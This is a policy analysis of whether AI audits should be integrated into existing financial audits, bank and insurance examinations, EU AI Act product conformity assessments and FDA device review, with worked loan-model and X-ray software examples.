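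Other agencies also have powers over AI. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division said that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. The Chamber, the Bipartisan Policy Center, and Chilson and Rinehart cite this statement. Chilson and Rinehart also point to product liability, under which the maker of a driverless car could have to pay for an accident that its AI caused.

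BSA points out that the accountants who audit public companies answer to the PCAOB, and that their professional body requires them to keep clients' information confidential. BSA cites these duties to argue that AI auditing must develop much further before the law should require it, but they are also a reason to have those accountants assess AI. Each additional auditor is another party that could leak personal data or trade secrets, some of which the existing auditor already holds.

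Another advantage of existing audits is that someone may act on the findings. If FDA reviewers are not satisfied with a device, its maker cannot sell it. A specialist's report on the loan model might have no effect unless a law or contract attached a consequence to it.

However, a power to investigate is different from an audit. In its 2026 letter, BSA said that regulators may request documents where a potential violation exists, but that companies should not have to report them routinely. Under that limit, a regulator would look at the loan model only after it had reason to suspect a problem, and rejected applicants rarely see enough to give it that reason. The argument from existing powers is therefore strong for banks and medical devices, where officials routinely examine companies, and weaker in areas such as hiring, where they mostly respond to complaints.

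### What a separate audit costs

If the same loan model were audited twice, staff would have to explain it twice and hand over many of the same documents. BSA worries most about smaller companies, which may lack the money to prepare for an audit and hire qualified auditors.

There are few public figures on cost, and they measure different things. AI Audits USA, which sells audits, advertises a price for checking hiring tools for bias. The California Senate Appropriations Committee gives official state estimates in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), on a bill to register AI auditors, and *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), on the automated-decision bill. CalChamber (2025), which led a business campaign against AB 1018, quoted another Senate estimate for that bill.

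| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,950 a year | AI Audits USA | Bias audit of one hiring tool, at the seller's advertised price |
| "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | AI audits and assessments in general, with no source given |
| $300,000 to $600,000 | Brundage and colleagues | A level 1 audit of a frontier developer, as a very uncertain estimate |
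| $5 million to $10 million a year | California Senate Appropriations Committee | The state's cost of running a register of AI auditors |
| Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year | California Senate Appropriations Committee | Local agencies' cost of complying with all of AB 1018 |
| Nearly $80 million | CalChamber, citing the Senate's analysis | The cost of all of AB 1018 to four state bodies |

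The cheapest audit in the table costs less than a hundredth of the frontier audit because it is a statistical check of one hiring tool, while the frontier audit examines a whole developer. The AB 1018 figures cover everything the bill would require, not just audits. This argument depends on how the cost of a combined audit compares with that of two separate ones, and none of the figures shows this.

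NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes a breakdown of audit costs from the AI company Hugging Face, which listed technical expertise, legal and standards expertise, knowledge of the social context, data preparation and computing power. The bank's existing auditor already has much of the legal and contextual knowledge, but would still have to buy the technical expertise, the data and the computing power. So integration would probably save money, but less on a technically demanding audit than on a simple one.

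NTIA also recorded replies to the Chamber. One group said audits cost little compared with developing an AI system, and another said tiers of auditing could reduce the cost. NTIA thought the costs were manageable. It mentioned a standards board that would spare everyone from developing their own audit standards, and tools that let auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data. Both would also make separate AI audits cheaper.

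Some of the duplication that companies complain about comes from differences between state AI laws, not from existing audits. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual third-party audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws share a template but differ in their agencies, audit mandates and whistleblower rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois would let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, provided that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Recognizing another standard in this way removes duplication without making AI assessment part of another audit.

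### Two auditors, two verdicts

Separate audits could also contradict each other. Suppose 100 people from each of two districts apply to the bank for a loan, and 80 from the first and 60 from the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people. One auditor checks whether creditworthy applicants have the same chance of a loan in both districts, and finds that they do, because all were approved. A second auditor compares approval rates and reports a disparity, 80% against 60%. The bank cannot satisfy the second auditor without refusing people who would repay, lending to people who would not, or both.

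The two auditors disagree because they have chosen different definitions of fairness, not because either has made a mistake. As Chilson and Rinehart point out, a system that meets one definition often cannot meet another. A single audit under lending law would at least give the bank one answer, but integration does not guarantee a single audit. If accountants, bank examiners and a programme auditor each cover the loan model in their own way, the bank could end up with three verdicts instead of two, and someone would have to decide which assessor takes the lead.

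### Certificates without agreed criteria

BSA's main argument is that AI auditing is immature. It says the field lacks comprehensive standards, a framework to govern auditors' conduct, and enough qualified people, test data and computing power. NTIA conceded much of this even though it recommended audits for high-risk systems. It reported a "dearth of consensus technical standards" and quoted the accounting firm PwC's warning that, without accepted standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings provide.

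NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, made the same complaint in June 2026 when it asked the governor of Illinois to veto the state's new law, which the governor later signed. From 2028, the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. NetChoice objected that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models, so developers could face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to meet an undefined requirement.

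One advantage of an integrated audit is that the auditor does not have to reach a conclusion about AI in general. A bank examiner reaches a conclusion about lending, and an FDA reviewer reaches one about a medical device. Both use criteria that predate the AI in question, and readers know roughly what the conclusions mean. They would learn less from a certificate stating that the bank's AI is "trustworthy."

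But it can also mislead customers, who may hear that the bank passed its annual audit and assume that the auditors examined the loan model when they did not. Existing auditors who did examine it would face some of the same difficulties as specialists, because analysts in any profession can reach very different answers to the same question. Chilson and Rinehart cite a study in which 73 research teams used identical survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Their answers ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one.

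The internal impact assessments that BSA proposes also lack settled criteria. There is also some tension in BSA's position. It complained that AI auditors lack oversight but opposed AB 1405, which would have required California to register them and accept public reports of their misconduct. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded only a letter of concern from BSA about the bill, but by August 2025 BSA (2025) opposed it, saying that together with AB 1018 it would short-circuit the creation of global standards.

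Lawmakers who wait for standards may never find them ready. The Chamber was already calling for more research and standardisation in 2023. NTIA expected better methods to come partly from requiring evaluations, which would give people a reason to build them. It also noted criticism that industry dominates the bodies that write the standards, so companies that dislike audits have some influence over when the standards arrive.

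### Where AI stops and software begins

A law that requires "AI audits" has to define AI. Chilson and Rinehart object that NTIA's definition covered nearly all significant software, because it included any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given purpose. A spreadsheet that scores loan applications with a fixed formula would arguably qualify. But it would be odd if a narrower definition let a bank escape an audit by replacing its machine-learning model with that spreadsheet, since a rejected applicant would be no better off.

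Deciding which systems count as AI gets harder as software companies add AI to ordinary products. In its analysis of AB 1018, the California Senate expected counties to review all their systems for compliance, including the tools they use for online testing. An integrated audit largely avoids this problem, because accountants ask whether a system matters to the accounts and programme auditors ask whether it affects the programme. Neither has to decide whether the system is AI.

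Lawmakers can draw other boundaries, however. They can limit audits to high-risk uses, although in 2023 the Bipartisan Policy Center considered it an open question which uses are high-risk. Or they can define which companies to audit instead of defining the technology, as the laws on frontier developers do by referring to computing power and revenue. The boundary argument is therefore a good argument against auditing everything called AI, but a weak one against auditing a handful of named companies.

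### An audit built for another question

The main objection to integration is that an audit designed to answer one question may leave others unexamined. BSA, which opposes mandatory AI audits, inadvertently supports this point when it writes that the "goal of financial audits is to protect investors" and distinguishes that setting from AI. For example, a bank that rejects creditworthy people from one district may lose far too little interest for its accountants to care about, however diligent they are.

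Supporters can reply that lawmakers and regulators decide what an audit covers and can require it to cover more. A banking regulator could require the examiner to compare the model's error rates across districts, and a legislature could tell programme auditors to test any algorithm that decides who gets a benefit. SIIA's proposal works roughly like this, with each agency choosing the checks for its own sector.

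The reply is sound in principle, but acting on it takes more than a new rule. The regulator needs the authority to write the rule, and Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI* notes that NTIA acknowledged some federal agencies may lack it. The auditors need criteria for the new question, and the standards are still immature. They also need people who can test a model, and SIIA acknowledged that agencies would need money from Congress to train and hire them. An existing audit with new criteria and a team of AI specialists contains most of a specialised audit. It still differs in that the auditor already knows the business and has someone to report to.

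To help settle the matter, researchers could plant faults in several copies of a loan model, including an error that affects one district or a monitoring alarm that does not work. They would give some copies to bank examiners working under a widened rule and others to AI specialists, with the same time and access. Comparing how many faults each group found, and at what cost, would show how much the examiners' knowledge of lending makes up for their lesser knowledge of AI. Investigators could also study real cases in which an audited organisation's AI system harmed people. They could establish whether the system was within the auditors' scope, whether the auditors examined it, and whether anyone acted on what they found.

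If auditors mostly missed harms because the AI systems were outside their scope, widening the scope might be enough. If they examined the systems and still missed the harms, changing the rules would do little without different auditors. If they found the harms but nobody acted, a specialist's report might well have been ignored too.

Even a favourable result would apply only where an existing audit can be widened to cover AI. The bank has several such audits, but a legislature would have to create most of the audit for a frontier developer's safety testing from scratch.

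## How financial audits and bank and insurance supervision handle AI

Accountants and government examiners already have reasons to look at a bank's loan model. Accountants check whether the annual accounts are right, and examiners check whether the bank is run safely and legally. Insurance supervisors do similar work on insurers, and in 2026 twelve US states tried out a common set of AI questions.

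### What a financial auditor looks for

Auditors of financial statements look for material misstatements, which are wrong or missing figures or disclosures that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, but a smaller error can also be material, for example if it makes a loss look like a profit.

At larger US public companies, auditors also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. These are only some of a company's internal controls. They include a check that stops a clerk from recording a loan twice, but normally not a check on what a chatbot tells customers.

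Suppose the bank has $10 billion in loans and uses its model to estimate that borrowers will fail to repay 2% of that. The bank sets aside an allowance of $200 million, and any increase in the allowance reduces its profit. If the bank earns $400 million before tax, the auditor might treat an error of $20 million as material. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the loss estimate would reach that threshold, so the auditor has good reason to test the model.

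The auditor would probably begin with the data. One test is to pick 60 loans at random from the model's input file and compare them with the original loan documents. If 5% of the records were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 1 in 20. The auditor also checks that the file adds up to the $10 billion in the bank's ledger, because even a perfect model would give the wrong answer if the file left out a portfolio of bad loans.

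The auditor next examines change control, the rules on who may alter the model. They compare the version that produced the year-end figure with the version the bank approved, and check whether someone other than the programmer tested each change. Machine learning makes this harder because retraining a model on new data can shift its estimates without anyone editing the code.

The bank's managers are supposed to question the estimate before it goes into the accounts. They may also adjust it for events the model's data doesn't cover, such as the closure of a large local employer. The auditor reads the records of that review and asks for the reasoning. If the estimate fell by $30 million and nobody asked why, the control failed, even if the new figure is correct.

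The auditor then compares past estimates with outcomes. If the bank expected to lose $60 million over the past year and lost $85 million, it needs to explain the difference, and an unforeseen recession might be a good explanation. The auditor can also make an independent estimate and compare it with the bank's.

None of these tests requires the auditor to explain why the model gave an applicant a particular score. An auditor can therefore audit an estimate from a fairly opaque model, but errors can cancel out. If the model overstates losses in one district by $15 million and understates them in another by the same amount, the total is right and the accounts may be fine, even though borrowers in the first district may pay too much or be turned away.

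Suppose the bank's customer service chatbot wrongly says that customers can skip a payment without a fee. If 2,000 customers believe it and each pays a $35 late fee, they lose $70,000 in total, or 0.35% of the auditor's threshold. The chatbot also produces no figure in the accounts, so even an auditor who knew a lot about AI would normally have no reason to test it.

That would change if customers sued and the bank would probably have to pay a large sum, because the accounts would have to include the expected cost. US auditors who find a likely illegal act must also tell management, unless it is clearly trivial. But these duties do not require auditors to look for bad advice, and customers have already lost their money by the time a lawsuit is large enough to matter to the audit.

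### What the audit regulators have said

US regulators have so far imposed few new requirements on companies' accountants and auditors who use AI in financial reporting, according to Ho in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. The Securities and Exchange Commission's accounting staff do not plan to issue prescriptive guidance for now because the technology is changing quickly, but they may issue reminders about using it appropriately.

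The PCAOB, which oversees auditors, asked for public comment on its priorities after it got new leadership in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that dozens of letter writers urged the board to address threats to audits and company accounts, with AI among the most pressing. Older standards still largely govern the AI tools that auditors use, according to a member guide from CalCPA, a professional body for California accountants.

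Most of this discussion is about whether accounts and audits stay reliable when people use AI to prepare them. Better standards on that could help the auditor test the bank's loss estimate, but they would not give the auditor a reason to test the chatbot.

### How bank supervisors check a model

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US bank supervisors relied on for 15 years. It was in force in 2023, when the Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that financial companies were already applying model risk guidance to AI. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the same basic steps.

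The bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. It then ranks them by importance, based on each model's purpose and how much business depends on it. A model that influences decisions on $10 billion of loans would rank high, while the bank might only monitor a minor one.

The next step is validation, which normally happens before the bank first uses the model. Validators examine the model's design and data and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. The bank keeps monitoring the model afterwards, in case its customers or the economy change. The agencies also want "effective challenge" throughout the model's life, meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough in the bank to get the model changed.

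Internal audit examines whether the validators did rigorous work and whether the bank followed its own policies, but it generally does not repeat the validation. For example, the agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with limits on its use. An internal auditor could check whether the bank set those limits.

Government examiners come last, after the bank's own validators and internal auditors. They can read the bank's model inventory, validation reports and internal audit findings, and look more closely at any model that seems weak. This lets a small team cover a bank with many models, but the team depends heavily on the bank's own tests.

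The new guidance has several limits that matter here:

- **It is not binding.** The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.
- **It is mainly for large banks.** The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
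- **It is about the bank's own losses.** The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Unfair rejections would count only if they cost the bank something, such as lost interest or a fine.
- **It leaves out simple tools.** Basic spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules do not count as models.

Because the guidance leaves out simple tools, it has the same spreadsheet loophole as a narrow law on AI audits.

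The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The laws on lending discrimination did not change, but examiners lost guidance specific to these models.

### Generative AI in bank examinations

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the loan model but not a chatbot built on a language model. The agencies expected banks to choose their own suitable controls for generative and agentic systems, and said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

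By June, regulators had nonetheless begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, US regulators were asking banks, among other things, whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks for better recovery plans. This scrutiny mostly concerns whether banks can withstand an attack or a failure, and it would do little to help a customer wrongly charged a late fee.

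*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the group representing state supervisors had published its own questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many are far below the $30 billion threshold, so examiners could use the playbook at banks that the federal guidance mostly doesn't apply to.

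In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave federal examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so the framework is not limited to systems that outperform people.

The framework clearly endorses assessing AI within existing examinations. The OCC (2026) told examiners that they "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category". They are to ask how AI changes the risks they already examine, such as credit losses, failed operations and breaches of the law. The framework covers AI used in credit decisions and customer service, including loan models and chatbots.

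The OCC also suggests grading systems by what could go wrong and how autonomously they act, rather than by how advanced they are. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This test is better than the one in the April guidance, which excludes some systems because of the technique they use. For the chatbot, an examiner could ask what it may tell customers, who monitors its answers, and who can switch it off.

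However, the OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). To force a bank to fix a weakness, examiners would need to tie it to an existing law or an unsafe practice.

Opinions differ on how bank supervisors should handle AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. State attorneys general disagree with the federal agencies' approach and want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants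 regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Harker may be right that examiners know what to ask, but that helps only if they can make a bank act on what they find.

### The insurance regulators' pilot

States regulate insurance in the US, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). State regulators conduct financial examinations to assess whether an insurer can pay its claims, and market-conduct examinations to assess how it treats customers. They therefore already have an examination that focuses on harm to customers.

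The NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool adds questions about AI to these reviews. It is a set of four optional forms, which the law firm Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists:

| Form | What the regulator asks about |
|---|---|
| **Exhibit A** | How much the insurer uses AI |
| **Exhibit B** | How the insurer governs AI and manages its risks, as a narrative or a checklist |
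| **Exhibit C** | Details of high-risk AI systems |
| **Exhibit D** | The data behind the models |

Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag suspicious claims, and the model flags too many honest customers from one district. An examiner would learn from Exhibit A that the insurer uses AI for claims, and from Exhibit B who is responsible for it. With Exhibits C and D, the examiner could ask how the insurer validated the model and what data it was trained on. A market-conduct examiner could then pull a sample of delayed claims and see what happened to the customers, which a specialist with access only to the model could not easily do.

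The pilot mainly concerns harm to consumers, including inaccuracy, discrimination, lack of transparency and loss of privacy, according to Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*. It also covers the risk that AI could weaken the insurer's finances. California will separately require insurers to assess how AI, among other risks, could affect their finances, as Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reported in November.

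Twelve states joined the pilot, which began in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Participation was voluntary because the NAIC has no power to bind states. Some states built the tool into scheduled examinations, while others sent it out as a stand-alone questionnaire, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

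The results reported by summer were mostly about the process. According to NAIC (2026) minutes, the states had met almost weekly and planned to revise the tool, which they now call the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, in response to feedback. Two rounds of public comment were scheduled before regulators would consider a version for adoption at their fall meeting.

The pilot shows that regulators can cover AI in an existing examination without first creating a new profession. It is weaker evidence that they can find faults this way. An insurer can describe a thorough validation process on a form even if its staff did the work badly, and an examiner who only reads the form will not notice. Better evidence would be the number of problems examiners confirmed by testing a model or checking customer files, and how many of those they would have missed without the tool.

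Insurers objected to the design before the pilot began (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). ACLI, the trade association for life insurers, accepted in a letter on an earlier draft that regulators need to understand how companies use AI, but it asked for a narrower tool that focuses on outcomes, avoids unnecessary complexity and protects confidential information (ACLI, 2025, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*).

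The request to focus on outcomes is reasonable, since a customer cares more about a wrongly refused claim than about the insurer's committee structure. But regulators would need detailed information to connect a bad outcome to a model. A drawback of confidentiality is that policyholders would have to trust the regulator to act on answers they cannot see.

### Skill, mandate or purpose

Four possible failures show how far these arrangements reach. The insurance column assumes a similar failure at an insurer.

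| Failure | Financial auditors | Bank examiners | Insurance examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model badly misestimates total losses | Likely to test for it if the error could be material | Likely to look at it through model-risk supervision | Can look at it in a financial examination |
| A model treats people from one district unfairly | Unlikely to look unless a large liability follows | Can look at it under lending law | Can look at it in a market-conduct examination |
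| A chatbot gives customers costly wrong advice | Unlikely to look unless a large liability follows | Can ask about it under the OCC's framework | Can look at it in a market-conduct examination |
| A frontier developer's unreleased model breaks into outside systems during a test | Look only at the effect on the developer's accounts | Look only at the effect on banks | Look only at the effect on insurers |

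For financial auditors, the main obstacle is purpose. Hiring the best AI specialists available would not give them a reason to test the chatbot.

Bank examiners have a wider purpose and strong legal powers, and much of the gap comes from how their agencies choose to use those powers. The OCC left generative AI out of its guidance in April, then gave examiners a framework for it in November without waiting for Congress. It could presumably narrow that framework just as quickly. Examiners also need more training, as well as established methods for validating advanced AI. In a May report, the OCC listed unsettled validation methods and a lack of explainability among the challenges of more advanced AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

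Insurance regulators are in the best position to look for harm to customers, since market-conduct examinations exist for that purpose. The pilot has not yet shown whether regulators' staff can judge the answers, or whether states will use an optional tool consistently.

Supervisors are also better placed than a single company's auditor to catch faults that many banks share, because they can compare results across banks that bought the same model. The federal agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still expect banks to understand and validate the models they buy.

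A bank supervisor can ask how a bank protects itself from a dangerous model, but has no mandate to oversee the frontier developer's hacking test of that model.

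## How product-safety certification and public-programme audits handle AI

Bank and insurance examiners mostly review AI that a company is already using. Product certifiers review it earlier, because a manufacturer cannot sell a regulated product until it has passed a conformity assessment. National audit offices usually review algorithms later, after a government agency has spent public money on them. European law now specifies what certifiers must check in an AI product, and audit offices have examined individual government algorithms in some detail.

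### Who checks what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. The system's intended use determines who checks that the provider has met these requirements.

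Some AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift or many medical devices. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, this AI goes through the product's existing conformity assessment, which then also covers the Act's requirements. Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer add the AI tests and documents to the files it already keeps under product law. A maker of diagnostic software can therefore deal with one notified body and prepare one set of documents. This is an integrated audit that uses criteria written for AI. If product law lets a manufacturer skip the notified body by following official standards, it can still do so if those standards also cover the AI requirements.

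Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses outside product law, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Most of these had no certifier before, and lawmakers did not create one. The provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. Only biometric systems on the list, such as remote facial recognition, can need a notified body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A European bank that built its own loan model could therefore start using it without outside approval, although its supervisor could examine the model later.

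General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, need no certificate before release. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their developers. It also supervises most systems that developers build on their own models, but not those related to regulated products. If a frontier developer turned its model into a diagnostic device, it would still have to meet the rules for such devices.

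| Type of AI | Who checks it before sale or use | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | A notified body, where product law requires one | 2 August 2028 |
| A listed sensitive use, such as credit scoring | The provider itself, except for some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| A general-purpose model | Nobody certifies it; the AI Office supervises the developer | Since 2 August 2025 |

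How much outside checking an AI system gets depends more on which institutions already existed than on how much harm the system could do. A loan model that no outsider has approved could wrongly reject thousands of applicants, while the safety software in a single type of lift may need a certificate.

### Later dates and a long grace period

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved both dates back. The European Union said this was mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems. American trade associations cited missing standards as an argument against separate AI audits, but Europe had the same problem when it tried to build on existing audits.

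Products already on the market get even more time. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without an AI Act assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. If one company launches software for reading scans in July 2028 and a competitor launches a similar product in September, only the competitor has to meet the AI requirements at launch. The first company could sell its version for years, and might put off a major improvement to avoid the full assessment.

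The Commission also has to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and product law. By August 2027 it must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI requirement. It must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures by then. This is a sensible way to remove duplication, but it leaves manufacturers only about a year to use the guidance before the product deadline.

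### The dispute over medical devices

Annex I to the Act divides product laws into two sections. The AI requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but for products covered by Section B, they mostly take effect only when the Commission writes them into the rules for that product. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

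The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a wider reform of the medical device rules, would have moved medical devices to Section B too. The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority in March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. In May, however, the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep devices in Section A, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

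The industry association MedTech Europe wanted the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company whose software helps pathologists detect cancer. The company must already show that the software works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. In the association's view, a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check for patients.

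The AI Act does not impose a separate procedure, though that would be a good objection if it did. Team-NB, which represents the notified bodies for medical devices, pointed out that Article 43(3) already provides for an integrated assessment. It also thought developers would face the same requirements in either section, because lawmakers would have transferred those requirements into the device rules.

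Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) disagreed. It warned that devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it, and that copying requirements into the device rules would not close the gap. Much depends on how faithfully the Commission copies them. According to Gleiss Lutz, the proposal required the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes detailed device rules. That is a weaker duty than applying them directly, so the warning seems reasonable, at least until the detailed rules exist.

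Both sides would leave the assessment to the notified bodies. They disagree about which criteria those bodies should have to apply.

How the two sets of rules fit together is still undecided, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the device reform to become the main forum for deciding it. The Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported.

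### One diagnostic device, from file to hospital

Suppose a company plans to launch software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays after August 2028, and the current rules still apply. It can consult the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), joint guidance from the EU's expert groups on medical devices and AI. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of the guidance, explains that the AI Act does not change a device's risk class under the device rules. Most diagnostic software is in a class that needs a notified body.

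The company first states what the software is for and who should use it. It then lists what could go wrong, tests the software on X-rays that were not used for training, and gathers clinical evidence. Under the AI Act, it must also explain where the training images came from, which patients they under-represent, and how a radiologist can overrule the software.

The notified body then sends auditors to the company to check whether staff follow the procedures for designing, testing and correcting the software, while its technical reviewers read the product file. Under the AI Act, the reviewers can have full access to the training and test data where they need it. They can ask for more tests, and must run their own if the company's tests do not satisfy them. If other methods fail to settle a question, they can ask for access to the model, including its learned parameters. For a single product,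 this is more access than Brundage and colleagues expect a level 1 auditor of a frontier developer to have, and the company cannot negotiate it away.

Access to a company's test data can matter a great deal. Say a company tests its tumour-detection software on 1,000 X-rays that each show a tumour. Of these, 900 come from modern machines, and the software finds the tumour in 855. The other 100 come from an older type of machine, and it finds only 70. The overall detection rate is 92.5%, which would meet a target of 90%, but the software misses three in ten tumours on X-rays from the older machines. A reviewer who can see the test data can break down the results by machine and find the problem.

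A good device reviewer might have asked for that breakdown even before the AI Act, since the device rules already require evidence that a product works as intended. The Act makes the breakdown harder to overlook because it requires data suited to the places where people will use the system. Here, the AI criteria complement the reviewer's knowledge of hospitals.

If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and the company can sell the software across the EU. The notified body then normally audits the company's procedures every year. The company must keep monitoring how the software performs, and national authorities can order the software off the market if it proves dangerous.

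### When the model changes, and how long approval takes

The company will probably want to retrain its model when it gets more X-rays. The AI Act lets a provider describe planned changes in advance and have them assessed with the original product. The plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided the software still finds at least 90% of tumours on every type of machine. An update within those limits would not need a new AI assessment. If the company wanted the software to find broken ribs as well, it would have to go back to the notified body.

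This is a practical version of what Brundage and colleagues want for frontier developers, which is for each finding to last only as long as its assumptions hold. It is easier to do for the X-ray software, which has one purpose and a measurable error rate. Nobody could write such a short list of limits for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

Certification under the current device rules commonly takes more than a year, and the rules set no single deadline for the whole assessment. An AI company could have a better model ready before the old one is certified. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that the device reform would make notified bodies' timelines more predictable and end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification. Manufacturers would save time and money, but patients would lose a guaranteed review of the whole product, and the annual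 audits would have to make up for that loss.

### Whether notified bodies can cope

About 50 notified bodies certify products under the main medical device regulation, and they were short of capacity before the AI Act. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for recertifying older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, largely because notified bodies could not recertify them all in time. Much of that work is therefore due close to the date when the AI rules start to apply to devices.

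Notified bodies also need a new designation to assess AI. The amended Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives them a transition period. A body that already certifies devices can assess the AI in them if a national authority has checked its independence and AI competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It can combine this application with the one under the product rules where those rules allow it. Team-NB warned that medical device bodies might not be able to avoid a new designation, and stressed that lawmakers had extended the transition by only one year.

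The designation covers specific kinds of AI. To assess the X-ray software, a notified body would need one code for medical devices and another for machine learning on images. If the company added a language model to draft the radiologist's report, the notified body would also need a code for generative AI. A government therefore has to confirm that the existing assessor has the right specialists.

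These codes are better than assuming that a body able to certify pacemakers can also assess neural networks. They show that an authority has reviewed the body's staff and procedures, but not how many faulty systems those staff would catch.

### How the United States reviews the same device

In the United States, the FDA itself would review the X-ray software instead of relying on notified bodies. It has no separate AI law to apply and treats the AI as part of the device. The company would often have to show that its software is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. This usually does not require a new clinical trial. The FDA aims to decide most such applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

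Congress gave the FDA a way to handle updates in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes its intended changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Europe and the United States have therefore reached a similar solution, though only Europe has a general AI law.

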